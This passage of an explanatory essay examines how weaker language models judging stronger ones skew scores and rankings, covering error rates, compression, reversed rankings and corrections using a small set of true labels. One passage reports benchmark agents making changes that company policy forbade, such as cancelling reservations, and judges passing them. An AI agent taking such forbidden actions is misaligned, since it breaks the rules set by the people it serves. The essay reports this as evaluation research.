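# Weaker language models as judges of stronger ones: underrating, bias and fairness in peer evaluation

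## How models judge one another, and what a judge's errors do to a score

"LLM-as-a-judge" is the practice of having one large language model grade another's answers. It spread because human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another, while automatic metrics, which typically count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work poorly for open-ended writing. A language model can quickly apply the same instructions to any number of answers. Companies and researchers now use these grades to rank models on leaderboards, to help decide whether a new version is ready for release, and to supply the reward signal in training.

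Judging becomes difficult when the model under test is better than its judge, and a newly released model may be better than every judge available. A judge that makes mistakes can score a model too low or too high, rank two models in the wrong order, or misjudge the gap between them. These errors do not always occur together, so every score on a leaderboard can be wrong even when the ranking is right.

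### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard judge as a simple function that takes an item to evaluate and a fixed context, and returns a verdict. The context may include a rubric (a list of criteria), worked examples, or a reference answer (a correct answer to compare with the one being graded). The judge cannot look anything up or run code, so it must rely on its own knowledge for anything the context leaves out. The survey points out that the judge may therefore penalise a valid approach just for being unfamiliar.

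In pointwise judging, the judge grades a single answer, for example with a mark out of ten or just "correct" or "incorrect". In pairwise judging, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set of answers at once. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn against converting freely between these formats. A judge can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it sees the two side by side. It can also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. The choice of format can therefore change a ranking even when the judge is strong.

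A judge given a reference answer mostly has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Without a reference, the judge has to know or work out the answer itself, and a weaker judge is likely to fail at this.

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, uses both main formats. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 open-answer questions graded by an "equality checker" model. For GDPval-AA, a test of office work such as documents, spreadsheets and diagrams, the company uses pairwise judging. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes the first version, in which two models responded to the same prompt, Gemini 3 Pro declared a win, a loss or a tie, and the results were converted to Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. Neither of the top two models, GPT-5.2 with 1428 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399, was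 the judge. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced the single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026.

### Why the newest model often gets a weaker judge

When a model that outperforms all earlier ones is released, there is no stronger model to grade it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, argue that this is also when cheap grading would be most useful, because people still know little about what the new model can do. Letting the new model grade itself is a poor solution, since models tend to favour their own answers more than the quality warrants (self-preference). If the operator instead switches to the newest judge at every release, the old scores will have come from a different judge, so the operator must either grade everything again or compare scores from two judges.

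"Weaker" here means less accurate on the task. Size and release date are unreliable guides to this, though people often use them. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B (27 billion parameters) had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). Qwen was also newly listed, and it did not outscore these two models that were already in the table.

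The evidence is mixed on how closely a model's skill at judging follows its skill at answering. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for a close link. It ranked 15 models twice, once by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline model's and once by how well their verdicts on other models' answers matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.839 on one set of instructions (AlpacaEval) and 0.971 on a more technical one (Arena-Hard). These figures exclude every comparison on which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, which removed 58.3% and 50.7% of the cases respectively. The correlation fell sharply when those cases were included, so the result applies to clear-cut comparisons. GPT-4o's preferences also affect both rankings, so a model that shares them may do well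 in both.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found that better answerers tended to be better judges across 11 judges and 21 tasks. They also measured, question by question, the correlation between a judge answering correctly and grading another model's answer correctly, controlling for whether that answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never exceeded 0.5. Knowing the answer did not guarantee spotting a mistake. On exam questions that Llama 3.1 405B had answered correctly, its grading reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only about 60% when the other model was wrong.

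In safety grading, task accuracy may not predict judging ability at all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges on three datasets and found no general capability that consistently predicted how well a model judged. Task accuracy therefore seems a fair guide for choosing a judge when the candidates differ widely in ability and the cases are clear, but a poor one for a particular question or a specialised kind of verdict.

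### From two error rates to a score

Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that a true label, from an answer key or an expert, settles which. In the notation of Dorner and colleagues, three numbers then describe what happens when a judge grades a model:

- b is the share of the model's answers that are truly good, which is the score it deserves.
- p is the true positive rate, the share of good answers that the judge accepts.
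- q is the true negative rate, the share of bad answers that the judge rejects.

The judge's acceptances come from two places. Good answers make up a share b of the total, and the judge accepts a fraction p of them, which contributes bp. Bad answers make up 1 − b, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction 1 − q of those, which contributes (1 − b)(1 − q). The measured score is the sum:

measured score = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + b(p + q − 1)

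The second form is the useful one because it is linear in b. A model with no good answers still scores 1 − q, and each extra point of true quality adds only p + q − 1 points to the score. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) call the judge a "linear filter" because it multiplies the true difference between two models by p + q − 1. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, a term from work on diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

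Two hypothetical judges illustrate the line. The first accepts 80% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones (p = q = 0.8). The second is lenient, accepting 96% of good answers (p = 0.96) but rejecting only 25% of bad ones (q = 0.25).

| Judge | True score b | Measured score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, q = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 | −0.16 |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| p = 0.96, q = 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.939 | +0.039 |
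| p = 0.96, q = 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.876 | +0.276 |

The first judge underrates the strong model and overrates the weak one, which shrinks a true gap of 60 points to 36 but preserves their order. The lenient judge overrates both models, so the strong model's score doesn't look too low on its own, but its lead shrinks from 30 points to about 6. This shrinking of differences is called compression, and it can happen whether the scores are too low or too high.

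The balance between the two errors determines where the bias changes sign. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the crossing point as (1 − q)/(2 − p − q). A judge overrates models below this point and underrates models above it. The point is 0.50 for the first invented judge and about 0.95 for the lenient one, which therefore underrates only models that are almost perfect. A judge weaker than the model it grades may overrate or underrate it, depending on which mistakes the judge makes. Whether real judges tend to be lenient has to be measured.

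Grading more answers makes the raw score more precise but does not remove its bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, for which the crossing point is 0.75, and gave it 1,000 answers at a time. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of b.

Compression makes sampling noise a bigger problem. Assuming independent answers, separating the two models at 0.90 and 0.60 by two standard errors would take about 15 questions per model if every verdict were correct, but about 170 under the lenient judge.

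How much a judge's errors shrink the differences between models also affects which judge one should pick. Collot and colleagues describe two candidates for spotting policy violations in a set where 8.3% of the responses were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B is more accurate overall, by 90% to 85%, because harmless responses are so common. But if p is the share of violations caught and q the share of harmless responses cleared, the factor p + q − 1 is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so a real difference of 10 points between two models would show up as 6.1 points under A and 4.9 under B.

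### When the order can break

If p and q are the same for every evaluated model and p + q exceeds 1, a model's expected score rises linearly with its true accuracy. The judge's errors shrink the gaps between models, but with enough answers the ranking is still correct. If p + q is below 1, the judge is worse than a coin flip and the ranking reverses. Given enough answers, a judge that beats guessing can therefore get the ranking wrong only if p or q varies with the model under evaluation.

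A stronger model may more often give correct answers that the judge cannot follow, which lowers p, the share of correct answers the judge accepts, for that model alone. Suppose a model with accuracy 0.90 has p = 0.80, while a model with accuracy 0.85 and more familiar answers has p = 0.90. If q, the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, is 0.80 for both, the better model scores 0.74 and the worse one 0.795. The extreme case is a judge whose own answers serve as the answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each such judge understated the accuracy of models more accurate than itself, and whole rankings can reverse.

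In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured p and q separately for each evaluated model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and the answer key supplied the true labels. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final letter removed and said whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, at 0.766 against 0.718, but Mistral Large, as judge, reversed the order, scoring Gemma 0.699 and Qwen 0.826. It rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers (p = 0.746) and hardly any of Qwen's (p = 0.988), while q was low for both, at 0.348 for Gemma and 0.395 for Qwen. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, scoring Gemma 0.667 and Qwen 0.782, although it is larger than either model and belongs to the same family as Gemma 3 12B.

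A model that picks the right letter after thin or muddled reasoning is correct by the answer key, but the judge is instructed to reject insufficient reasoning. Part of the gap in p may therefore reflect how the two models write out their work rather than what the judge knows, though the effect on a leaderboard would be the same.

Results for other subjects in the same study were different. In law, Mistral Large substantially overrated both models but put the gap between them at 0.025, close to the true gap of 0.026. This accuracy was a coincidence. The judge's error rates were high enough (p + q − 1 was below 0.2 for both models) that they should have shrunk the gap to almost nothing, but they differed between the models by just enough to restore it.

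Anyone who knows p and q can invert the formula to recover the true score. For the first invented judge, a measured score of 0.74 gives (0.74 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.90, the true score. Lee and colleagues recommend doing this with rates estimated from a small set of human-labelled answers. Using rates measured on another model's answers can make the correction wrong. When Fiedler corrected both biology scores with rates measured on Qwen's answers alone, Gemma's apparent deficit under Mistral Large grew from 0.127 to 0.330, though Gemma was actually ahead by 0.048. The correction divides by p + q − 1, so it magnifies any mismatch in the rates when that factor is small.

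### From pairwise choices to ratings

The same line applies to pairwise judging, with the share of comparisons a model truly wins in place of b. Turning many such results into one number per model takes a further step, for which leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a rating and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the usual Elo scale,

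P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A computer then searches for the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. On this scale the 29 points between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the first GDPval-AA would mean that GPT-5.2 wins about 54% of their meetings. Only differences matter, since adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction, and so the scale needs an anchor, something whose rating stays fixed. In the second version of GDPval-AA, systems-analysis.ru reports, work by human experts sits at roughly 1000.

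Judge errors also compress ratings, and if the error rate is constant, they shrink the largest leads most. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever models it compares. A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of its comparisons, but with this judge it wins 58%, which implies a lead of only 59 points. A model 400 points ahead should win 91% but wins 75%, which implies a lead of 187 points. A model that should win every comparison would win only 80%, for a measured lead of 241 points. Real judges probably err less when one answer is plainly better, which would soften the effect.

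Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each question as an opponent. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer follows the same kind of curve and depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Because the method estimates ability and difficulty together, it can place models that answered different questions on one scale, provided the sets of questions overlap. Some versions add a term for how severely each judge marks in general, but that term alone cannot correct errors that affect some models more than others.

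## When the judge knows less than the model it marks: reversed rankings and the need for true labels

A judge's errors can distort a ranking when they affect some models more than others. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that knows less than the models it marks can even reverse the ranking. They also work out how many true labels an evaluator needs to correct the scores, and find that using a judge weaker than the evaluated model can at best halve that number.

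### How a ranking turns upside down

The proof covers yes/no questions and uses the judge's own answers as the answer key. It assumes every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 plus 10 more.

On the first 80 questions both models match the key and score full marks. On the other 20 the key is wrong, so a model that answers correctly loses the point. A model that answers wrongly gains it, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer and the judge has given the same one. Model A therefore earns 80 points for correct answers and 15 for mistakes, which makes 95. Model B earns 80 and 10, which makes 90. In general, under these assumptions,

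measured score = judge's accuracy + (1 − model's accuracy)

so every gain in true accuracy lowers the score by the same amount.

| | True accuracy | Score from the judge's key | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Model A | 85 | 95 | +10 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 | −20 |

B ranks second even though its score is correct, because A's score is 10 points too high. A judge can therefore reverse the order of two models without underrating either.

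The assumption is strong, since a better model will usually miss a few questions that a weaker one gets right. Dorner and colleagues defend it as an approximation, citing Mania and Sra (2020), who observed that when one classifier beats another on real data, it is right on most of the examples the other gets right. The ranking can still reverse when there are some exceptions. A model that got 79 of the judge's 80 questions right, and 11 of the other 20, would be as accurate as B but score 88, still behind A. With yes/no questions, the order of two models flips whenever the better one's advantage on the questions the judge gets wrong is larger than any advantage it has on the questions the judge gets right.

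If the models' errors were independent of the judge's, A would score about 71 and B about 74, so B would stay ahead by a smaller margin. More answer options also weaken the reversal, because a model and the judge can both be wrong but choose different answers. If their wrong answers matched a third of the time, A would score 85 and B about 83.

The risk of a reversed ranking therefore depends on how far the judge's errors overlap with those of the models it marks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that using a judge's answers as the key especially inflated the scores of less accurate models from the judge's own provider or family, as one would expect if related models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges choosing the better of two answers on RewardBench, a test set for judges. Frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones, but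 their errors were more strongly shared. Errors overlapped less between the two groups than within either group. Errors in judging may overlap differently from errors in answering, but these results suggest that an open-weight judge marking a frontier model could distort the ranking less than the proof allows.

Dorner and colleagues illustrate the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used the answers of GPT-4, which is 84% accurate, as the key for marking Claude Sonnet and two fictitious models, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. They then used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate, to mark the ten best models on the HELM leaderboard as of July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not completely reversed. Part of the disorder was inevitable, because Llama-3 70B was itself one of the ten and always matches its own answers.

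To separate the effect of shared errors from that of low accuracy, the researchers built an artificial judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. This judge was far less accurate than Llama-3 70B, yet it preserved the ranking of the same ten models almost perfectly.

### Why high agreement does not protect a ranking

People often justify using a judge by citing its agreement rate, the share of its verdicts that match the true labels. On MT-Bench, a test in which judges compare chatbots' replies, agreement with experts was 85%. In the earlier notation, agreement is bp + (1 − b)q. It depends only on how many mistakes a judge makes, while the bias of a score also depends on their direction.

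If a judge agrees with the true labels on 85% of answers, it makes 15 mistakes per 100. The model's score is 15 points too low if all 15 are good answers the judge rejected, and 15 points too high if all 15 are bad answers it accepted. With an agreement rate of r, the bias can therefore reach 1 − r in either direction, provided the model gave enough good or bad answers for the judge to get wrong.

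The judge's errors can also raise one model's score and lower another's. Suppose one model has a true score of 80 and loses 15 points to wrongful rejections, while another has a true score of 60 and gains 15 from wrongful acceptances. They score 65 and 75, so the worse model ranks 10 points ahead, although the judge agrees with the true labels 85% of the time for both. The agreement rate r can rule out such a reversal on its own only if the true gap exceeds 2(1 − r), which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by only a point or two, so ruling out a reversal between them this way would take agreement above 99% on every model.

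This is the worst case, and most judges make mistakes in both directions. But the agreement rate does not show how close a given judge is to the worst case. In the example with models A and B, the judge agreed with the truth 80% of the time for both.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few true labels

The remedy is to measure the bias of each model's score directly and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference does this with a large set of cheap judge verdicts and a small set of answers that also have true labels. Take a model whose true accuracy is 90% and a judge with p = q = 0.8:

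1. The judge marks 10,000 of the model's answers and accepts 74% of them.
2. An expert labels another 200 answers, which the judge also marks. The expert accepts 88% of this sample and the judge 73%, so the judge is 15 points too low.
3. Adding those 15 points to the 74% gives a corrected score of 89%.

The method doesn't require an explanation of why the judge errs. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the corrected score is right on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. Other corrections, including those in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and the work of Lee and colleagues, model the judge's error rates instead.

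An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. The 10,000 verdicts measure the judge's average very precisely, but the correction rests on only 200 answers, and in this example its standard error is about 3.0 points. Ignoring the judge and reporting the expert's 88% would have given a standard error of 2.1 points. The corrected result is less precise because the judge disagrees with the expert so often that its bias is harder to measure than the model's accuracy.

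A weighted version of the method avoids this loss by mixing the corrected score with the plain average of the labels, using the weight that gives the least noise. Here the best weight on the corrected score is a little over a quarter, and the standard error falls to 1.9. With the best weight, the result is never noisier than the labels alone, but in this case the 10,000 judge verdicts reduce the noise very little.

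The size of the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels across a model's answers. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variation in the true labels that the judge's verdicts can account for. More verdicts can remove the noise from that share, but only more labels can reduce the rest. Even with unlimited verdicts, the variance of the estimate is still 1 − ρ² times what the labels alone would give. This makes each label worth at most

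1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. In the example ρ is about 0.41 and the factor is 1.2, so the 200 labels do the work of about 240. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double their value, and one of 0.9 would multiply it by about five.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes/no verdicts. The latest revision of their paper narrows this claim to cases where the evaluator picks the answers to label at random, without using earlier results to decide what to label next, and the method does not model how verdicts depend on the particular question.

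### Why a weaker judge can at most double the value of a label

The cap becomes severe when the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model answers correctly. Dorner and colleagues use this condition to represent a new model that is better than its judge. They prove that ρ² then cannot exceed one half, assuming agreement of at least 50%, so using the judge can at most double the value of each true label.

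If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with the true labels on 90% of them, yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. A judge that agrees with the true labels on fewer than 90% of these answers makes more mistakes than it would by accepting them all without reading them.

The judge can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. The best possible judge with 90% agreement with the true labels would reject all 10 bad answers in every 100, along with 10 good ones. A rejection would then raise the chance that an answer is bad from 10% to 50%. Even so, the gain is only a factor of 1.8. The paper's more general proof implies a cap of 2b for a model with accuracy b, so the gain can approach a factor of two only when the model is nearly perfect.

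The judge that reversed models A and B is much further from this ideal. It accepted every wrong answer the two models gave, and the cap for such judges is 1.125. With the numbers used above, the gain is about 1%. True labels would restore the correct order, but the judge would add almost nothing to the correction.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. If a judge accepts 90% of answers at random and the model it marks is right 90% of the time, the judge's average score is correct and its agreement is 82%, but its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, so ρ is zero. The evaluator can't make use of the judge's lack of bias without knowing about it, and finding out takes as many labels as measuring the model's accuracy from scratch.

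The compression factor p + q − 1 is a better guide. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed this factor when the judge does better than guessing, and that the factor also sets a lower limit on ρ². In their experiments, the actual gains were much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one.

A gain of 2 halves the cost of labelling but doesn't change its order of magnitude. Separating two models with accuracies of 90% and 92% by two standard errors takes about 1,640 labels per model, if the samples are independent. A gain of 2 would reduce that to about 820, and a gain of 1.2 to about 1,360.

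### Tests on real models

For MMLU, Dorner and colleagues again used each judge's answers as the key and calculated the largest gain that the observed correlation would allow. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 70B judged six models. The gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama-2 7B, which was so much weaker than its judges that the theorem's condition did not apply. The gain stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3 70B, where the theorem would have allowed more.

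The limit also held for open-ended answers on MT-Bench. GPT-4 compared the replies of six models, including itself, and the majority verdict of human experts supplied the true labels. The gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the specific gains are out of date. But the theorem doesn't depend on when the models were made, so anyone who knows b, p and q for a newer model and judge can calculate the cap.

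Fiedler published such rates in 2026 for the biology questions on which Mistral Large ranked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in the wrong order. Mistral Large agreed with the answer key on only about 65% of Gemma's answers, while Gemma was 77% accurate, so the judge was weaker in the theorem's sense. The cap was 1.01, so the judge's verdicts were almost no use for correcting Gemma's score. On Qwen's answers, the judge agreed with the key about 82% of the time and Qwen was 72% accurate, so the twofold limit did not apply. Even so, the cap was only about 1.4.

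Fiedler also ran the weighted correction on both models, with separate labels for each. It put Gemma ahead by 0.149 with Mistral Large as judge (95% interval 0.059 to 0.237) and by 0.137 with Gemma 4 31B (0.042 to 0.224). The ranking was now correct, but the true lead was only 0.048, which the first interval excluded and the second barely included. The sample may have been unlucky. When a judge is this uninformative, the method relies mostly on the labelled answers, so a sample that happened to favour Gemma would raise both estimates.

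### Ways around the limit

The theorem compares the judge's skill at marking with the evaluated model's skill at answering. When checking is much easier than solving, a model that could not have found the answer may still mark it reliably, and the twofold limit no longer holds. In the generalised result, if the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the cap rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in principle make each label as useful as four.

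This advantage shrinks as models improve. Suppose a judge can check solutions with p = q = 0.95. If a model solves 60% of the problems, each true label combined with the judge's marks is worth about five true labels alone. If a later model solves 97%, the judge's error rate of 5% exceeds the model's 3%, and each true label is worth only about 1.5. Easy checking therefore helps most on problems that the new model still often fails.

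Graded verdicts, in which the judge reports the probability that an answer is correct instead of a plain yes or no, help a little. Dorner and colleagues took the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to the four options of each MMLU question, and used the probability of the evaluated model's answer as its mark. This raised the gain for every model they tested, but the gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the slightly weaker GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It slightly exceeded two for Llama-3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The theoretical guarantee is also narrower here, because it covers only prediction-powered inference and not all possible corrections.

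Another option is stratified sampling, which splits the questions into groups and corrects the score within each. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects, and its verdicts would be more useful there. The researchers treated the 57 MMLU subjects as groups. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, the gain was larger in most subjects than in the exam as a whole, but never exceeded a factor of two. When Claude and Llama judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in 6 subjects for Claude and in 1 for Llama. The proof does not cover choosing which answers to label as the results come in, for instance those on which the judge seems unsure.

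### Equal bias is enough for a ranking

All these calculations aim at an accurate score for each model, but a ranking can be correct without one. If a judge marks every model 10 points too low, the order and the gaps between models are still correct. Unequal bias can also preserve the order, as when error rates that are the same for every model compress the scores. With enough answers, the order will be correct if the bias of every score is smaller than half the smallest true gap between two models.

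An evaluator who only wants a ranking can estimate the difference between two models directly, so that errors common to both cancel out. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for this. But the weights change from pair to pair, so a model no longer has a single score, and the comparisons may contradict each other, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

When two models are nearly equal, even a small difference in a judge's bias can reverse their ranking. On the mathematics questions in Fiedler's study, Gemma 3 12B's true lead over Qwen 2.5 7B was only 0.003. The judges' values of p + q − 1 showed no statistically clear difference between the two models, which could be mistaken for evidence of equal treatment. Yet Gemma 3 12B trailed by 0.046 in Mistral Large's raw verdicts and by 0.038 in Gemma 4 31B's, and both 95% intervals excluded a tie. The weighted correction reduced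 these false deficits to 0.009 and 0.008, with intervals that included the true difference, but it needed true labels for answers from both models.

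## Whether weak judges mark strong models too low or too high

Most experiments that measured the direction of judges' errors found that judges scored answers too high, because language models accept wrong answers far more often than they reject right ones. A very strong model gives few wrong answers, so it gains little from this leniency, and some judges mark it too low. The direction also depends on how much polish raises the judge's score, whether the judge can solve the problem itself, and whether one of the answers is its own.

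### Accepting when in doubt

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had nine models answer 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA, then compared the verdicts of eleven language models with those of human graders. The marking was easy because each judge saw the accepted answers. On a sample of the questions, individual human graders agreed with the human majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

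To estimate leniency, the researchers described each judge with two probabilities. P_c is the probability that the judge gives the correct verdict for the right reasons. Otherwise it is in effect guessing, and P₊ is the probability that it guesses "correct". A P₊ above 0.5 means the judge tends to accept answers when it guesses. P₊ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.82 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.87 for Mistral 7B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. The only strict judge in the table was JudgeLM 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, at 0.19.

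These numbers translate into the true positive rate p and the true negative rate q:

p = P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊

q = P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊)

Substituting them into the earlier formula for the crossing point, (1 − q)/(2 − p − q), leaves only P₊, so the leniency estimate is also the true score at which a judge's bias changes sign. GPT-4 Turbo should overrate models that get fewer than 69% of the questions right and underrate models that get more. For a model that gets 90% right, the expected score is 2.7 points too low. Even a lenient judge will make more false rejections than false acceptances when the share of correct answers is above its P₊. This explains why the judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections, despite their leniency.

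Thakur and colleagues conclude that small models are more inclined than large ones to accept answers, but P₊ does not show this clearly, since it was 0.82 for both the 8B and the 70B version of Llama 3.1. Small judges differ from large ones more in how often they guess. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B had nearly the same P₊ (0.87 and 0.90), yet the estimates imply that Mistral accepted about 26% of wrong answers and Llama about 12%, because Mistral guessed more than twice as often.

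Vague answers caused many of the judges' errors. In 900 hand-checked answers from Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. Despite such errors, Mistral 7B's ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. But the nine ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so they were probably easy to tell apart.

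Judges were much more lenient on a task with many acceptable answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for comments that would help the students fix them. All 14 models then marked every comment as valid or invalid, and human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

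The six labelled models did the task well, with valid comments making up between 86.5% (GPT-4) and 95.4% (Claude 3 Opus) of their output. A judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25 would give GPT-4 93.2%, almost 7 points too high, and Opus 95.0%, slightly too low. The true gap of 8.9 points would shrink to 1.9, so leniency hurts the best model mainly by raising its rivals' scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at writing the comments, was an unusually strict judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. With these rates, GPT-4 would score 78.8% and Opus 82.1%, about 8 and 13 points too low. The gap between them would be 3.3 points, still too small but closer to the true gap. A strict judge can therefore give less accurate scores but measure the differences between models more accurately.

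The study's largest single error was also an underestimate. One judge put the share of valid comments from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while human experts put it at 92.8%. Formatting failures may have contributed, since 9.7% of all verdicts were missing or did not match the comment they referred to.

Judges can be lenient even when they are stronger than the models they mark. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, 11 judges, most of them stronger than the three models they marked, accepted more answers than were correct. Averaged over three test sets, the excess ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. It was 1 to 7 points on school mathematics, 11 to 22 on the MMLU-Pro exam, and 23 to 36 on writing tasks, where the labels came from human preferences. Wrong answers are probably harder to recognise on the exam and the writing tasks, but the models may also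 have made fewer mistakes in school mathematics, leaving judges fewer to overlook.

### How a stronger judge and a policy document reversed the error

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured the same errors for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In the benchmark tau2-bench, an agent handles a customer's request to an airline or a shop. It can change database records but must refuse requests that company policy forbids. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 worked through 2,160 such conversations. Im and one other person labelled 120 of them, and Im weighted the results to represent the full set.

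GPT-4.1 mini also served as the basic judge, reading each conversation without the policy. It wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The agents had handled about 57% correctly, so the judge's score for them would be about 95%, or 38 points too high. These figures imply it accepted about 97% of good conversations and rejected only 8% of bad ones. Random noise does not explain these errors, because the judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice.

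In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the policy document in its prompt. With the document, its false passes fell only from 39.9% to 37.8%.

Im also tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the labelled conversations. Even the strongest judge passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it didn't have the policy. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agents had handled correctly, so it would badly underrate any agent that usually succeeds. Adding the policy had almost no effect on the weak judge.

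Part of this harshness may come from a different standard. The human labellers counted a conversation as compliant if the final state of the database obeyed the policy, even when the agent had corrected a misstep along the way. A judge checking the policy rule by rule could count the same misstep as a failure. The labellers also often disagreed about compliance, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the sample included only eleven forbidden changes. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol is much newer and more capable than either agent, so harshness can't be taken as a sign of a weak judge.

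The published rates from these experiments are enough to work out the true score at which each judge's bias changes from overrating to underrating.

| Judge | Task | p | q | Bias changes sign at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Quiz answers, reference shown | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quiz answers, reference shown | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | Quiz answers, reference shown | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
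| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comments on faulty programs | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Typical judge of the 14 | Comments on faulty programs | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | Customer service | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The calculation assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it marks. These rates often differ between models, and the experiments below suggest two ways they can change as the evaluated model gets stronger.

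### Favour towards the generally better model

A judge that is unsure whether a strong model's answer is correct may mark it correct. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight open models solve problems from three mathematics datasets and then judge each other's solutions in pairs. The judge decided whether both solutions were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. It saw every pair in both orders.

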